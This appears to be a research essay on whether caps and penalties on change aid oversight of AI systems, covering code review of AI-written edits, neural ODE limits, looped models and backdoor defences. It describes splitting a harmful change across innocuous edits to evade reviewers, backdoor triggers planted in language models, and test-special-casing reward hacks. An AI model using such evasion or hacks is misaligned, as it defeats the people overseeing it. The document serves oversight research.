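Baum and colleagues expected reviewers to do worse on large changes because these put more load on a reviewer's mind. They assumed that this load rises with the size of a change, but didn't measure it. If overload were the cause, reviewers with less working memory should have lost more accuracy on the large changes, but the data showed no clear sign of this.

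Reading speed is another possible cause. Reviewers spent more than twice as long on each line of the small change as on each line of B, and about five times as long as on each line of A. Of the factors the researchers examined, time spent was most strongly associated with the number of faults found. If slower reading is the cause, small edits will make review more reliable only while reviewers keep reading each one slowly, which may be hard when an AI system submits dozens a day.

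### Cutting one change into parts

The small change in that experiment contained less code than the large ones. An author can also make each edit smaller by splitting the same code into more edits, but the evidence that this makes review more reliable is weaker.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which 28 developers and graduate students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Pac-Man-style game. The changes added behavior for one of the enemies and reorganized a method that all the enemies use. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. The code contained three planted faults, so each group of 14 could find at most 42, counting each reviewer's finds separately.

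| Outcome | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the change into smaller edits did not measurably improve detection or save time, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

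In di Biase and colleagues' study, reviewers of smaller edits raised fewer false alarms, which are complaints about code that has nothing wrong with it. One participant, for example, wrongly claimed that a loop never used a variable that set how many times it ran. Fewer false alarms would save an overseer time and make real warnings more credible. But the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so the p-value of 0.03 for this drop is only modest evidence.

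The two groups of participants gave significantly different answers about whether the change was well structured and whether it covered too many features, in the directions the researchers expected. But they understood its purpose equally well, and the group with the split version found no more faults than the other group.

A penalty that leads a model to leave out unnecessary code has better support than a rule that makes it deliver the same code in more pieces.

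### Changes by AI systems and reviews by AI systems

Project records show a less consistent pattern than the experiments. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. More than 60% of the files in pull requests of two or three files later needed a bug fix. The rate was lowest for pull requests of about ten files and rose above 59% again for those of 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context.

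I wouldn't put much weight on that pattern. The association with size was weak. The study counted a file as faulty if the next pull request to touch it fixed a bug in it, and this labeled 57% of files as faulty. Small pull requests may also be more common in code that needs frequent fixes.

Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that reviewers would comment on any given file by about 8.7%, which compounds to a drop of about 60% over ten additional files. Files that did receive comments were slightly more likely to need a bug fix later, so comments don't prove that reviewers caught the faults. They also cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file of a change than in the last.

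For changes written by AI agents, size seems to be a poor guide to how long review takes. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge from what is known when a pull request opens, including basic measures of its size. They could explain only a modest part of either, and suspect that reviewers' availability and each project's habits matter a great deal. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a closer relation between size and the number of reviews and comments than earlier work had found between size and the time to merge.

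Some AI-written changes get no review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human authors. Among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests were merged without review, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. Maintainers seem to judge risk by the type of change, which is reasonable as long as each change is the type it appears to be.

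An overseer can also be another AI model. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (*Bigger Isn't Always Better*, 2026) had five models look for bugs in 150 code changes. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real bugs found with the share of reports that were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five, scored 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines, 0.800 on changes of 10 to 50 lines and 0.043 on changes of more than 150 lines.

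That collapse can't be explained by size alone. Kumar and colleagues planted one bug in each of 100 changes, none longer than 40 lines, and took the other 50 changes from real projects. Every change of more than 50 lines therefore came from a real project. For the real changes, they counted every line that the developers' fix had changed as the location of the bug, although many fixes also included reformatting and unrelated cleanup. A model could therefore lose points for not reporting bugs that didn't exist. The models tested are also no longer current.

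None of these researchers measured how many faults people catch in AI-written changes of different sizes. Until someone does, the best evidence comes from the study in which 50 developers reviewed changes to a text editor.

### Harm spread over many small edits

A reviewer who reads every line can still miss the swapped arguments. Suppose a function expects the old position of a column first and the new position second. A call that passes the new position first looks fine by itself, and so does the function. Baum and colleagues call this a delocalized defect, which can be found only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. People with more working memory found more of these defects, but had no advantage with other kinds.

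In that experiment, the function and the call were on the same page. If they arrived in separate edits a week apart, the second reviewer might never see the function.

Someone can use the same gap deliberately. For example, a program might email customer records to a company's accountants every month. One edit moves the accountants' address from the code to a settings file, a common way to tidy up. Another lets support staff change the settings through a web form, so they can correct mistakes without a programmer. A third opens the form to customers so they can update their own preferences. Each edit is short and has a sensible purpose, but together they let any customer redirect everyone's records.

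A cap on the size of each edit doesn't prevent someone from spreading a harmful change across several edits, and it may encourage this. Under a limit of 30 lines, even an honest author has to divide a 300-line change into at least ten edits, and will look for parts that make sense separately. The cap therefore gives a dishonest author an innocent reason to divide a change into parts that seem harmless separately.

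Splitting a change into smaller edits gives reviewers more chances to object. Suppose a reviewer would catch a harmful change 40% of the time if it arrived whole. If the author splits it into ten edits and the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of becoming suspicious at each one, the chance of catching it rises to $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With a 1% chance per edit, the overall chance falls to 10%. In this example, splitting improves detection only when the chance per edit is above about 5%. It therefore helps the overseer when every edit carries some sign of the harm, but it helps the author hide harm that exists only in the combination. Real reviews also aren't independent, since a reviewer who accepts the reason for the first edit is likely to accept the same reason for the next.

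An overseer who caps each edit therefore also needs to see the total change. One way is to look at the end-to-end difference between the last version that someone reviewed as a whole and the current one. This would show all three edits to the email program together. It would miss an edit that opens a database to the public on Monday if another edit closes it on Friday, because the two cancel out. The path length, which adds up the sizes of all the edits, would still count both, and a reviewer could then look through the history.

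Reviewing the combined change brings back the problem the cap was meant to solve, because that change may be as long as those in which reviewers found only 35% of the faults. A project could limit this by requiring a combined review after, say, every 200 lines of approved edits. It could also show reviewers related edits together, such as every edit that affects who can change the settings file. Baum and colleagues tested a version of this idea by varying the order of the parts within their large changes. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 faults per hour with the orders expected to help and 7.0 with the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

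The developers Ram and colleagues interviewed already ask for something similar. They want each pull request to deal with a single issue, and they mostly want the author to merge the intermediate edits into one before review. The reviewer then sees the total change for one issue. But the three edits to the email program would belong to three different issues, so someone would also have to review everything that affects the customer records, whatever reason each author gave.

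## Which computations a limit on change rules out

If a limit on change made some computations impossible, an overseer could stop looking for them. Most limits only increase the penalty on a computation or spread it over more steps. The clearest example of a limit that does make some computations impossible is in neural ODEs, where the state changes continuously.

### Paths that cannot cross

Suppose a flow on a line has to send every number $x$ to $-x$. The point that starts at 1 must end at −1, and the point that starts at −1 must end at 1. To swap places, they have to meet at some instant. From then on they have the same position and the same velocity, so they can never separate. No flow can therefore swap them, however fast it moves, provided its velocity has a bounded slope, as it does in ordinary networks. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019, *Augmented Neural ODEs*) trained a flow on this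 task, and it sent every point to zero, which gives the lowest average squared error a flow can approach.

Some tasks that involve no reversal are impossible for the same reason. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of separating the point 0 from the points −1 and ½ with a single threshold. The 0 starts between the other two and stays there because no point can pass another, so no single threshold can separate it from both.

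A residual network can jump from $x$ to $-x$ in one block with the update $F(x) = -2x$, which moves the number 1 a distance of 2. Capping the size of each step does not make the task impossible again.

A network can flip the sign of every input between −1 and 1 even if no step may move any number by more than 0.1. Ten steps shrink the numbers until they lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The next step flips their signs, which moves none of them by more than 0.1, and ten more steps expand them to their original size. The number 1 reaches −1 after 21 steps, along a path of length 2, the same length as a single jump from 1 to −1. With a limit of 0.01, the same method takes 201 steps.

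A smaller cap forces the network to squeeze the numbers closer together before it flips them. With a cap of 0.1, the differences between inputs shrink to a twentieth of their original size, so an error of 0.001 at that point grows to 0.02 by the end. A flow would have to bring all the inputs to a single point, and it could then never separate them.

The sign flip also needs a steep update, because the updates to two nearby inputs must differ by twice the distance between them. Limiting the update's slope does make the flip impossible. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) proves that no number of layers on a line can send $x$ to $-x$ if every layer's update has a slope between −1 and 1. Each layer changes the gap between two inputs by less than the gap itself, so the gap never changes sign.

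A five-layer network of this kind, trained on numbers between −10 and 10, had a mean squared error of 33.39, about the same as outputting zero every time. Giving the network one extra dimension reduced the error to below $10^{-10}$.

### The detour through an extra dimension

Dupont and colleagues add the extra dimension by appending zeros to the input. On a plane, a half turn around the origin takes $(x,0)$ to $(-x,0)$ without any two points meeting. The point that starts at $(1,0)$ follows a semicircle of length 3.14, 57% longer than the straight line to $(-1,0)$.

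Zhang and colleagues give a recipe for any continuous map $h$ that has a continuous inverse. It doubles the number of dimensions and moves each input along

$$y(x,t) = \left(x + \frac{1-\cos \pi t}{2}\,\delta,\;\; (1-\cos 2\pi t)\,\delta\right), \qquad \delta = h(x)-x.$$

The first half of the coordinates moves straight to the destination, while the second half moves out and back to keep the paths apart. For $h(x)=-x$, the path from 1 to −1 goes out to $(0,-4)$ and has a length of about 8.4. The construction guarantees that a path exists but isn't designed to keep it short.

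The detour can be almost as short as the straight line. If the half turn follows a flattened ellipse, $(x\cos\pi t,\ 0.1\,x\sin\pi t)$, the path from 1 to −1 has a length of 2.03, compared with 2 for the straight line. Halfway along, all the inputs lie within 0.1 of the origin, and an error of 0.01 in the second coordinate grows to 0.1 by the end. A kinetic energy penalty favors this route because it is shorter than a circular half turn. Finlay and colleagues combined their kinetic energy penalty with a Jacobian penalty, which discourages the flattened route because the velocity has to change steeply between neighboring points.

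Flows in higher dimensions face a related restriction. Dupont and colleagues consider a disc surrounded by a ring. A flow moves both, and then a classifier has to separate them with a straight line. A flow can bend and stretch the plane but can't tear it, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line can separate them.

A flow whose velocity varies with time still can't separate the whole disc from the whole ring without an extra dimension, because at every moment it is a continuous deformation of the plane. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) argues that it can, and correctly notes that two paths in such a flow can pass through the same place at different moments, but this doesn't make the deformation any less continuous.

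A flow can separate a finite set of training points by pushing the disc's points through the gaps between the ring's points. The flows of Dupont and colleagues eventually did this, but they needed many more function evaluations as training went on and did badly on new points. Because training never checks the whole region, even a proof that the separation is impossible may in practice mean only more computation and worse results on new points.

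Extra dimensions also helped on images. With the same number of parameters, they raised test accuracy from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST. They also reduced the number of function evaluations a flow needed to reach a loss of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 from about 100 to 50.

The residual stream of a language model has thousands of dimensions, so the ban on crossing paths probably excludes little that matters to an overseer. Zhang and colleagues prove that with one spare dimension, a flow followed by a linear layer can approximate any ordinary function whose output is one number. The flow leaves the input unchanged and writes the answer in the spare coordinate.

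### Four kinds of limit

An overseer could cap the size of each step, the path length or the end-to-end distance, or add a penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the training loss. The table applies these limits to three computations on a line. The first makes a single jump of 5, the second covers the same distance in 50 steps of 0.1, and the third takes 50 steps of 0.1 away from its input and then 50 back.

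| Limit | One jump of 5 | 50 steps one way | 50 steps out, 50 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step at most 0.5 | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Path length at most 6 | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| End-to-end distance at most 1 | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Penalty of 0.01 per unit of path length | adds 0.05 to the loss | adds 0.05 | adds 0.10 |

If each step can move the state by at most $c$, then $K$ steps can reach any point within a distance of $Kc$ from the start. Twelve layers with a cap of 0.5 can move a state by up to 6, and 24 layers can move it by up to 12. If designers can add layers freely, the cap doesn't rule out any final state.

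Adding layers loosens a limit on slope in much the same way. A single layer whose update has a slope below 1 can't turn $x$ into $2x$, but two layers can if each multiplies its input by $\sqrt2$. No number of these layers can turn $x$ into $-x$ on a line, so a slope limit excludes some functions at any depth, unlike a cap on step size.

Small steps can also contain complicated computations. Zhang and colleagues write an answer $F(x)$ in a spare coordinate using $k$ layers that each add $F(x)/k$. Increasing $k$ makes the steps arbitrarily small, but every layer still computes all of $F$. An overseer inspecting one of these layers would see a tiny update but would have to understand the entire function to explain it.

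A cap on path length, the total change across all steps, doesn't loosen when designers add steps. If the scale of the states is fixed, the cap rules out computations that end far from their starting state and those that take a long route to a nearby one. A cap on end-to-end distance limits only how far the final state is from the first, so it allows any amount of change in between.

A penalty doesn't rule out any computation outright, but if a network minimizes the total loss, its penalty is at most the amount by which changing the input reduces its task loss. For example, if a network can guess evenly among ten classes (a loss of about 2.3) without changing its input, the best network's penalty is at most about 2.3. With $\lambda = 0.01$ per unit of path length, its average path is at most about 230 units long.

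Adding steps also weakens a penalty on the squared size of each step, unless the penalty weights each step by its duration. Even with that weighting, the penalty only selects among routes, as in the uniqueness theorem of Kan and colleagues.

### Models that add steps at run time

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so capping how much each layer can change the state also limits the total change for each word. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers before it has to write down an intermediate result. A looped model can add passes, and in some, the user chooses how many.

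In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. With 32 passes through the loop, the state goes through $2 + 4\times32 + 2 = 132$ layers. During training the number of passes varied at random around an average of about 32, so the model works with many different numbers of passes.

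On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the model scored 0% with one pass. With the same weights and 32 passes, it scored 34.8% under strict grading of the answer's format and 42.1% under looser grading. Anyone who tested the model only with one pass would have concluded that it couldn't do this math. If each pass could move the state by at most 0.1, 32 passes could still move it by up to 3.2.

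More passes don't always help. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the model came close to its best score after eight passes. The model rescales its state to a standard length after each pass, so the distance between its first and last states can't grow without limit, though the total length of the path between them can.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes InfiLoop, a 7-million-parameter model that solves 97.9% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles and keeps improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Over 20,000 steps, a cap of 0.01 per step would let its state move a distance of up to 200.

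InfiLoop can run longer computations partly because it restrains its updates, learning how much of each one to accept. In earlier looped models, noisy updates overwrote correct deductions and even undid finished solutions, a problem that Liu calls latent overthinking.

Looped models may already make small steps without a penalty. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) measured the steps in a small model with three separately looped groups of layers. Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly over the first 5–10 passes. The moves from one group to the next were much larger, so a cap on each step would mostly affect those moves and the first few passes.

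If each step were half as long as the one before, the total path would never exceed twice the length of the first step, however many passes the model made. But Pappone and colleagues note that the steps can level off at a small size while their direction keeps changing. The state then circles within the same region, and its path grows with every pass.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra pass is a full run through the shared layers, so the time per word grows in proportion to the number of passes. In standard implementations, the memory that stores earlier words grows in the same way. The added time and memory discourage very long loops but don't set a limit that an overseer could rely on.

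A cap on how much each pass changes its input limits the total change only if the number of passes is also capped. In some models, that number is fixed. Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), runs its middle layers three times for every token.

An overseer still can't tell from the number of passes how many steps of reasoning took place. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that one pass updates every position in the text at once and generally doesn't correspond to one step of the task. The path can also continue from word to word. Geiping and colleagues could start each new word from the final state of the previous one, which saved one or two passes per word. If the path is limited only for each word, its total length over a thousand-word answer can then be a thousand times the limit.

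### What hard limits cost

The best evidence on hard limits in transformers concerns Lipschitz bounds. A network has a Lipschitz bound of $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Like the Jacobian penalty on flows, this bound limits how much the network can magnify differences between inputs, but it doesn't limit how far the network moves a state.

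Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step. The table shows how often models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of web text correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
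| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |

Newhouse and colleagues found that a bound of 10 cut accuracy almost in half. To match the ordinary model, they needed four times as much text and a bound too large to guarantee anything useful.

The bounds get so large because the stretching multiplies from layer to layer. If a block's update can stretch differences by a factor of 1, adding it to the input can double them, and 24 such blocks can stretch them by a factor of almost 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average,

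$$x_{k+1} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,x_k + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x_k),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. The average doesn't stretch differences if the block doesn't. But this guarantee requires small weights and small activations, and the models reached high accuracy only when Newhouse and colleagues relaxed those requirements.

The bound assumes the worst case at every layer, so the true stretching may be far smaller. On a test batch of 393,000 tokens, the model with a bound of $10^{264}$ had no activation above 160, while the largest activation in the unconstrained model was 148,480.

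The total bound also does little to restrict which answers a model can give. Dividing all the final word scores of the $10^{264}$ model by $10^{263}$ would lower its bound to 10 without changing which word it ranks first, although in practice a computer would round the differences between the scores to zero. The drop to 21.2% therefore seems to come from restricting every layer throughout training, and a different way of enforcing the same total might cause a smaller drop.

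On small tasks, tight bounds do little harm to performance. A character-level model of Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29, compared with a loss of 1.47 for a larger standard model. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the standard model may not have been well tuned, and the two models used different optimizers. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network with a bound of 15.2 that matched the 45% accuracy of a simple network with a bound of 7,618.8. The new network was also harder to fool with altered images.

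Hard bounds have become less of a handicap for image classifiers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a decade of progress on networks whose bounds prove that small changes to an image can't change its classification. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled such networks to billions of parameters and outperformed earlier ones on ImageNet, by 8% for the larger of two sizes of image change. Hard bounds may also become less of a handicap for transformers trained on text, but the results of Newhouse and colleagues are far from showing this.

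### Distance and complexity

Theory is more encouraging than these experiments about what bounded networks can represent. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build a transformer from layers such as

$$x - \tau\, W^\top\sigma(Wx+b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The limit on $\tau$ ensures that the layer never stretches differences. They prove that, with enough layers and dimensions, such transformers can approximate any function with a single-number output that obeys the same kind of bound. In principle, then, the bound excludes only the functions that break it. The theorem doesn't say how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights, so it is compatible with a large loss of accuracy in practice.

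Flows have a similar guarantee. In two or more dimensions, and under mild conditions on the layers, a flow that runs long enough can approximate any ordinary function to any desired accuracy, except in a small part of the space. So a flow could separate almost all of the ring from the disc by stretching a thin sliver of the ring and getting only that sliver wrong.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning and the rate of approximation by flows*, ask how long a flow has to run to reach a given map. They treat this time as an idealized measure of the depth a residual network needs. For increasing maps $\psi$ from the interval $[0,1]$ onto itself, and for simple layers with a limit on their total slope, they prove that the shortest time is

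$$\text{total variation of } \ln \psi'(x).$$

The total variation of a function is the sum of all its rises and falls, and the slope $\psi'$ measures how much the map stretches the line at each point. The required depth therefore depends on how often and how strongly the stretching varies along the line, not on how far points move.

For example, one map stretches the left half of the interval to cover nine tenths of it and squeezes the right half into the remaining tenth. It moves the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.9, a distance of 0.4. Its slope changes once, from 1.8 to 0.2, so the shortest time is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

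The map $\psi(x) = x + \sin(200\pi x)/(400\pi)$ adds a hundred ripples to the identity. It moves no point by more than 0.0008, but its slope swings between 0.5 and 1.5 a hundred times, so the shortest time is about 220. The ripples need 100 times the depth of the large shift, although they move points at most about a five-hundredth as far. A cap of 0.01 on end-to-end distance would therefore exclude the simple shift and allow the complicated ripples.

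These times depend on what a single layer can do. If a layer could compute a sine directly, it could add all the ripples in one small step.

In algorithms, too, the size of a change can differ greatly from the work needed to compute it. Adding 1,000 to a number takes one operation and changes the number by 1,000. Adding 0.001 only if the number is prime changes it by at most 0.001 but requires testing whether it is prime. If a layer runs that test internally and writes only the result into the state, none of the limits on displacement measures the work. A hidden trigger could similarly check an input for a complicated pattern and then make a small change that decides the output.

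## Which strategies training finds under a penalty on change

Unlike a hard limit, a penalty on change leaves every strategy open and only affects which one has the lowest total loss. Suppose a model has to repair a program that gives wrong results for some inputs. It could leave the program alone, add a special case for the inputs in the tests, fix the bug, or rewrite the program along with the code that checks its results. The numbers below are invented, and bold marks the lowest total in each column.

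| Strategy | Task loss (total at λ = 0) | Change | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Special-case the tested inputs | 0.35 | 2 | 0.45 | **0.75** | 1.35 |
| Fix the bug | 0.15 | 4 | **0.35** | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| Rewrite the program and its checks | **0.05** | 9 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.55 |

The real fix is best only when $\lambda$ is between 0.02 and 0.1. Below that range, the rewrite is best. Above it, the special case is best until $\lambda$ passes 0.325, after which doing nothing is best.

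Raising $\lambda$ can only shift the win to a strategy with less change. Suppose strategy A has the lowest total at $\lambda_1$ and B has the lowest at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Writing $L$ for task loss and $C$ for change,

$$L_A + \lambda_1 C_A \le L_B + \lambda_1 C_B, \qquad L_B + \lambda_2 C_B \le L_A + \lambda_2 C_A.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(C_B - C_A) \le 0$, so B can't involve more change than A. A penalty can therefore replace an unwanted strategy with the intended one only if the unwanted strategy involves more change. In the table, the penalty can eliminate the rewrite, but it makes the special case more attractive.

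Sometimes no weight $\lambda$ leads training to the fix. If the fix had a task loss of 0.30, it would beat the rewrite only when $\lambda$ is above 0.05, and the special case only when $\lambda$ is below 0.025. Raising $\lambda$ would then move the model directly from the rewrite to the special case, and both are unwanted.

### Removing backdoors by smoothing the layers

The most direct evidence that a change penalty can remove an unwanted strategy comes from work on backdoors. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, compared the directions of a language model's hidden states at consecutive layers. In a model with a backdoor, text containing the trigger made these directions differ more than usual between neighboring layers, mostly in the early and middle ones. The same text had little effect on this similarity in a clean model.

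Their defense fine-tunes the suspect model with a penalty on such disruptions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\big(1-\cos(x_k,\,x_{k-1})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next word, and the cosine term is averaged over the words of the text. Apart from a factor of two, the term for each layer is the angular change that Shibata and colleagues penalized in pretraining. With the usual $\lambda$ of 5.5, it counts 11 times as much against the prediction loss as the equally weighted version of their penalty did.

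The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the training text doesn't contain it and the backdoor stays inactive. Min and colleagues therefore use a small shift in the word embeddings in place of a trigger. They calculate which direction would raise the penalty, move every entry by 0.1 in that direction, and apply the penalty to the resulting states. The prediction loss still uses the original text.

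They planted backdoors by poisoning 500 training instructions, less than 1% of the dataset. The triggers were an odd word ("BadMagic"), a phrase about OpenAI, a sentence giving the current year, any one of these, or all three together. A triggered model either insulted the user or refused a harmless request. The defense used 100 clean examples and took under four minutes on one processor. The table shows how often the triggers worked, averaged over the five types.

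| Model and planted behavior | No defense | Fine-tuning on the same examples | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

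The penalty worked much better than plain fine-tuning, though some backdoors remained partly effective. The combination of three triggers still made Llama-2-13B refuse 25% of the time. The defense also reduced the success rates of two backdoors triggered by the subject of a request, such as Joe Biden, from 38.1% to 0.6% and from 89.1% to 3.5%.

The penalty lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades answers out of 10. In all six rows of Min and colleagues' table, the average score was lower than with plain fine-tuning on the same examples, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. They report that the defense preserves helpfulness, because the defended models scored about as well as the undefended ones, but the backdoored models that insulted users were already poor at this test.

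A separate test on a code-writing model shows the effect of the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. The trigger made the model insert an unwanted print command. Fine-tuning alone reduced the trigger's success rate from 63.4% to 3.1%. With the penalty, the rate was 4.4% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.9% at 5.5 and zero at 7. Removing the last traces of the backdoor lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 at 5.5 to 3.50 at 7, and the score fell further to 3.23 at 11.

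### Why backdoors are an easy case

A model's task loss on clean text is the same with or without a backdoor, so even a small penalty on change can favor removing the backdoor if it requires more change. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, is harder to remove because it scores better on the training tasks than the intended strategy does. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage, but not so large that it also discourages the intended strategy.

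The penalty also has to apply where the unwanted strategy is active, because smoothing the model's behavior on ordinary text can leave a rarely used strategy in place. When Min and colleagues left out the shifted embeddings, the penalty still reduced how often the odd word caused insults from 65.0% to 1.6%. But it reduced how often the word caused refusals only from 94.5% to 49.0%, compared with 19.6% for the full method.

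Min and colleagues suggest that backdoors cause abrupt changes because the model overfits a few poisoned examples. If that is right, a strategy learned gradually from many varied tasks may not cause abrupt changes. They also tested the penalty on a clean model against an attack that adds an optimized string to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 63% to 29% at $\lambda = 11$. The penalty can therefore affect more than planted backdoors, but the effect was much weaker than it was on backdoors.

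Their theoretical explanation is that small layer updates stop a trigger's effect from growing as it passes through the network. But small updates can still push nearby states apart, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than this argument is.

Later tests by other researchers were less favorable. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared several defenses on six backdoors, which made models produce insults, refuse requests or insert a secret key into code.

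| Model and defense | Average attack success | Relative loss of ordinary ability | Change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 99.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 99.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B, CROW | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 points |

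On Gemma, the penalty removed most of the backdoors but seriously harmed other behavior. On Qwen, it was hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues used a weight of 5.5 for refusals, whereas Min and colleagues had used 11, which may explain some of the failures. This difference can't explain the failure to remove backdoors from Qwen's code-writing, where none of the four existing defenses they tested reduced the success of one trigger below 74%.

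CROW did even worse in Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. Their backdoors made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. CROW reduced the attack success rate from 83.8% to 75.8% when the trigger was a random string, from 92.9% to 90.9% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 77.8% to 76.8% when it was a particular sentence structure. They trained only once, with a learning rate a tenth of the original. The defended models' helpfulness scores barely moved either, so the training may have been too weak to change much.

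In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), backdoored Llama-2-7B models generally scored substantially lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU after CROW.

Side effects may arise partly because wanted and unwanted behavior share parts of the model. Kim and colleagues found that the hidden-state direction associated with a backdoor overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. When they removed only the backdoor's direction from Gemma's weights, harmful responses rose by 14.0 points. Their method also protects four refusal directions, which a general penalty on change does not do, and it limited the increase to 5.8 points.

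Success against one strategy is also weak evidence of success against another. Iwahana and colleagues removed unknown backdoors by planting a backdoor of their own and then training it away. This worked when the two backdoors had the same purpose, even if their triggers looked very different. Removing a backdoor that caused insults barely affected one that caused compliance with harmful requests.

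An attacker who knows about the defense could also build a backdoor that causes less disruption between layers. Min and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it. Such a backdoor might be feasible, since Shibata and colleagues found that penalizing only a model's last layer moved the change to the layer before it.

### When the shortcut is the smaller edit

In code repair, an unwanted strategy can easily take less change than the intended one. Suppose a function returns the number of days in a month but ignores leap years, and the only leap year in its tests is 2024. A real fix adds 27 tokens:

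`if month == 2 and (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0): return 29`

A special case adds 11 and passes the same tests:

`if month == 2 and year == 2024: return 29`

A reward for small edits favors the special case over the real fix because it gives the model a bonus for changing less than a correct repair requires. If the original function has 60 tokens, the normalized edit distance is $27/87 = 0.31$ for the real fix and $11/71 = 0.15$ for the special case. Relative to the real fix, the special case has an excess distance of about −0.16. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used is 0.10 for the real fix and 0.26 for the special case.

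Counting negative excess as zero would remove the bonus, but the two repairs would then tie. Adding tests helps more, because the shortcut then needs a larger change while the real fix stays the same length. A special case for several years could use a list, such as `year in (2020, 2024)`, which grows by two tokens for each further year. With eight leap years in the tests, the list is as long as the real rule, and with nine it is longer. Hidden tests also help, because the model has no information about which years to list.

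The if-else shortcut that Farquhar and colleagues reported was long, so a penalty on length counted against it. Whether a penalty on size discourages special-casing depends on how many cases the tests cover and how complicated the real solution is.

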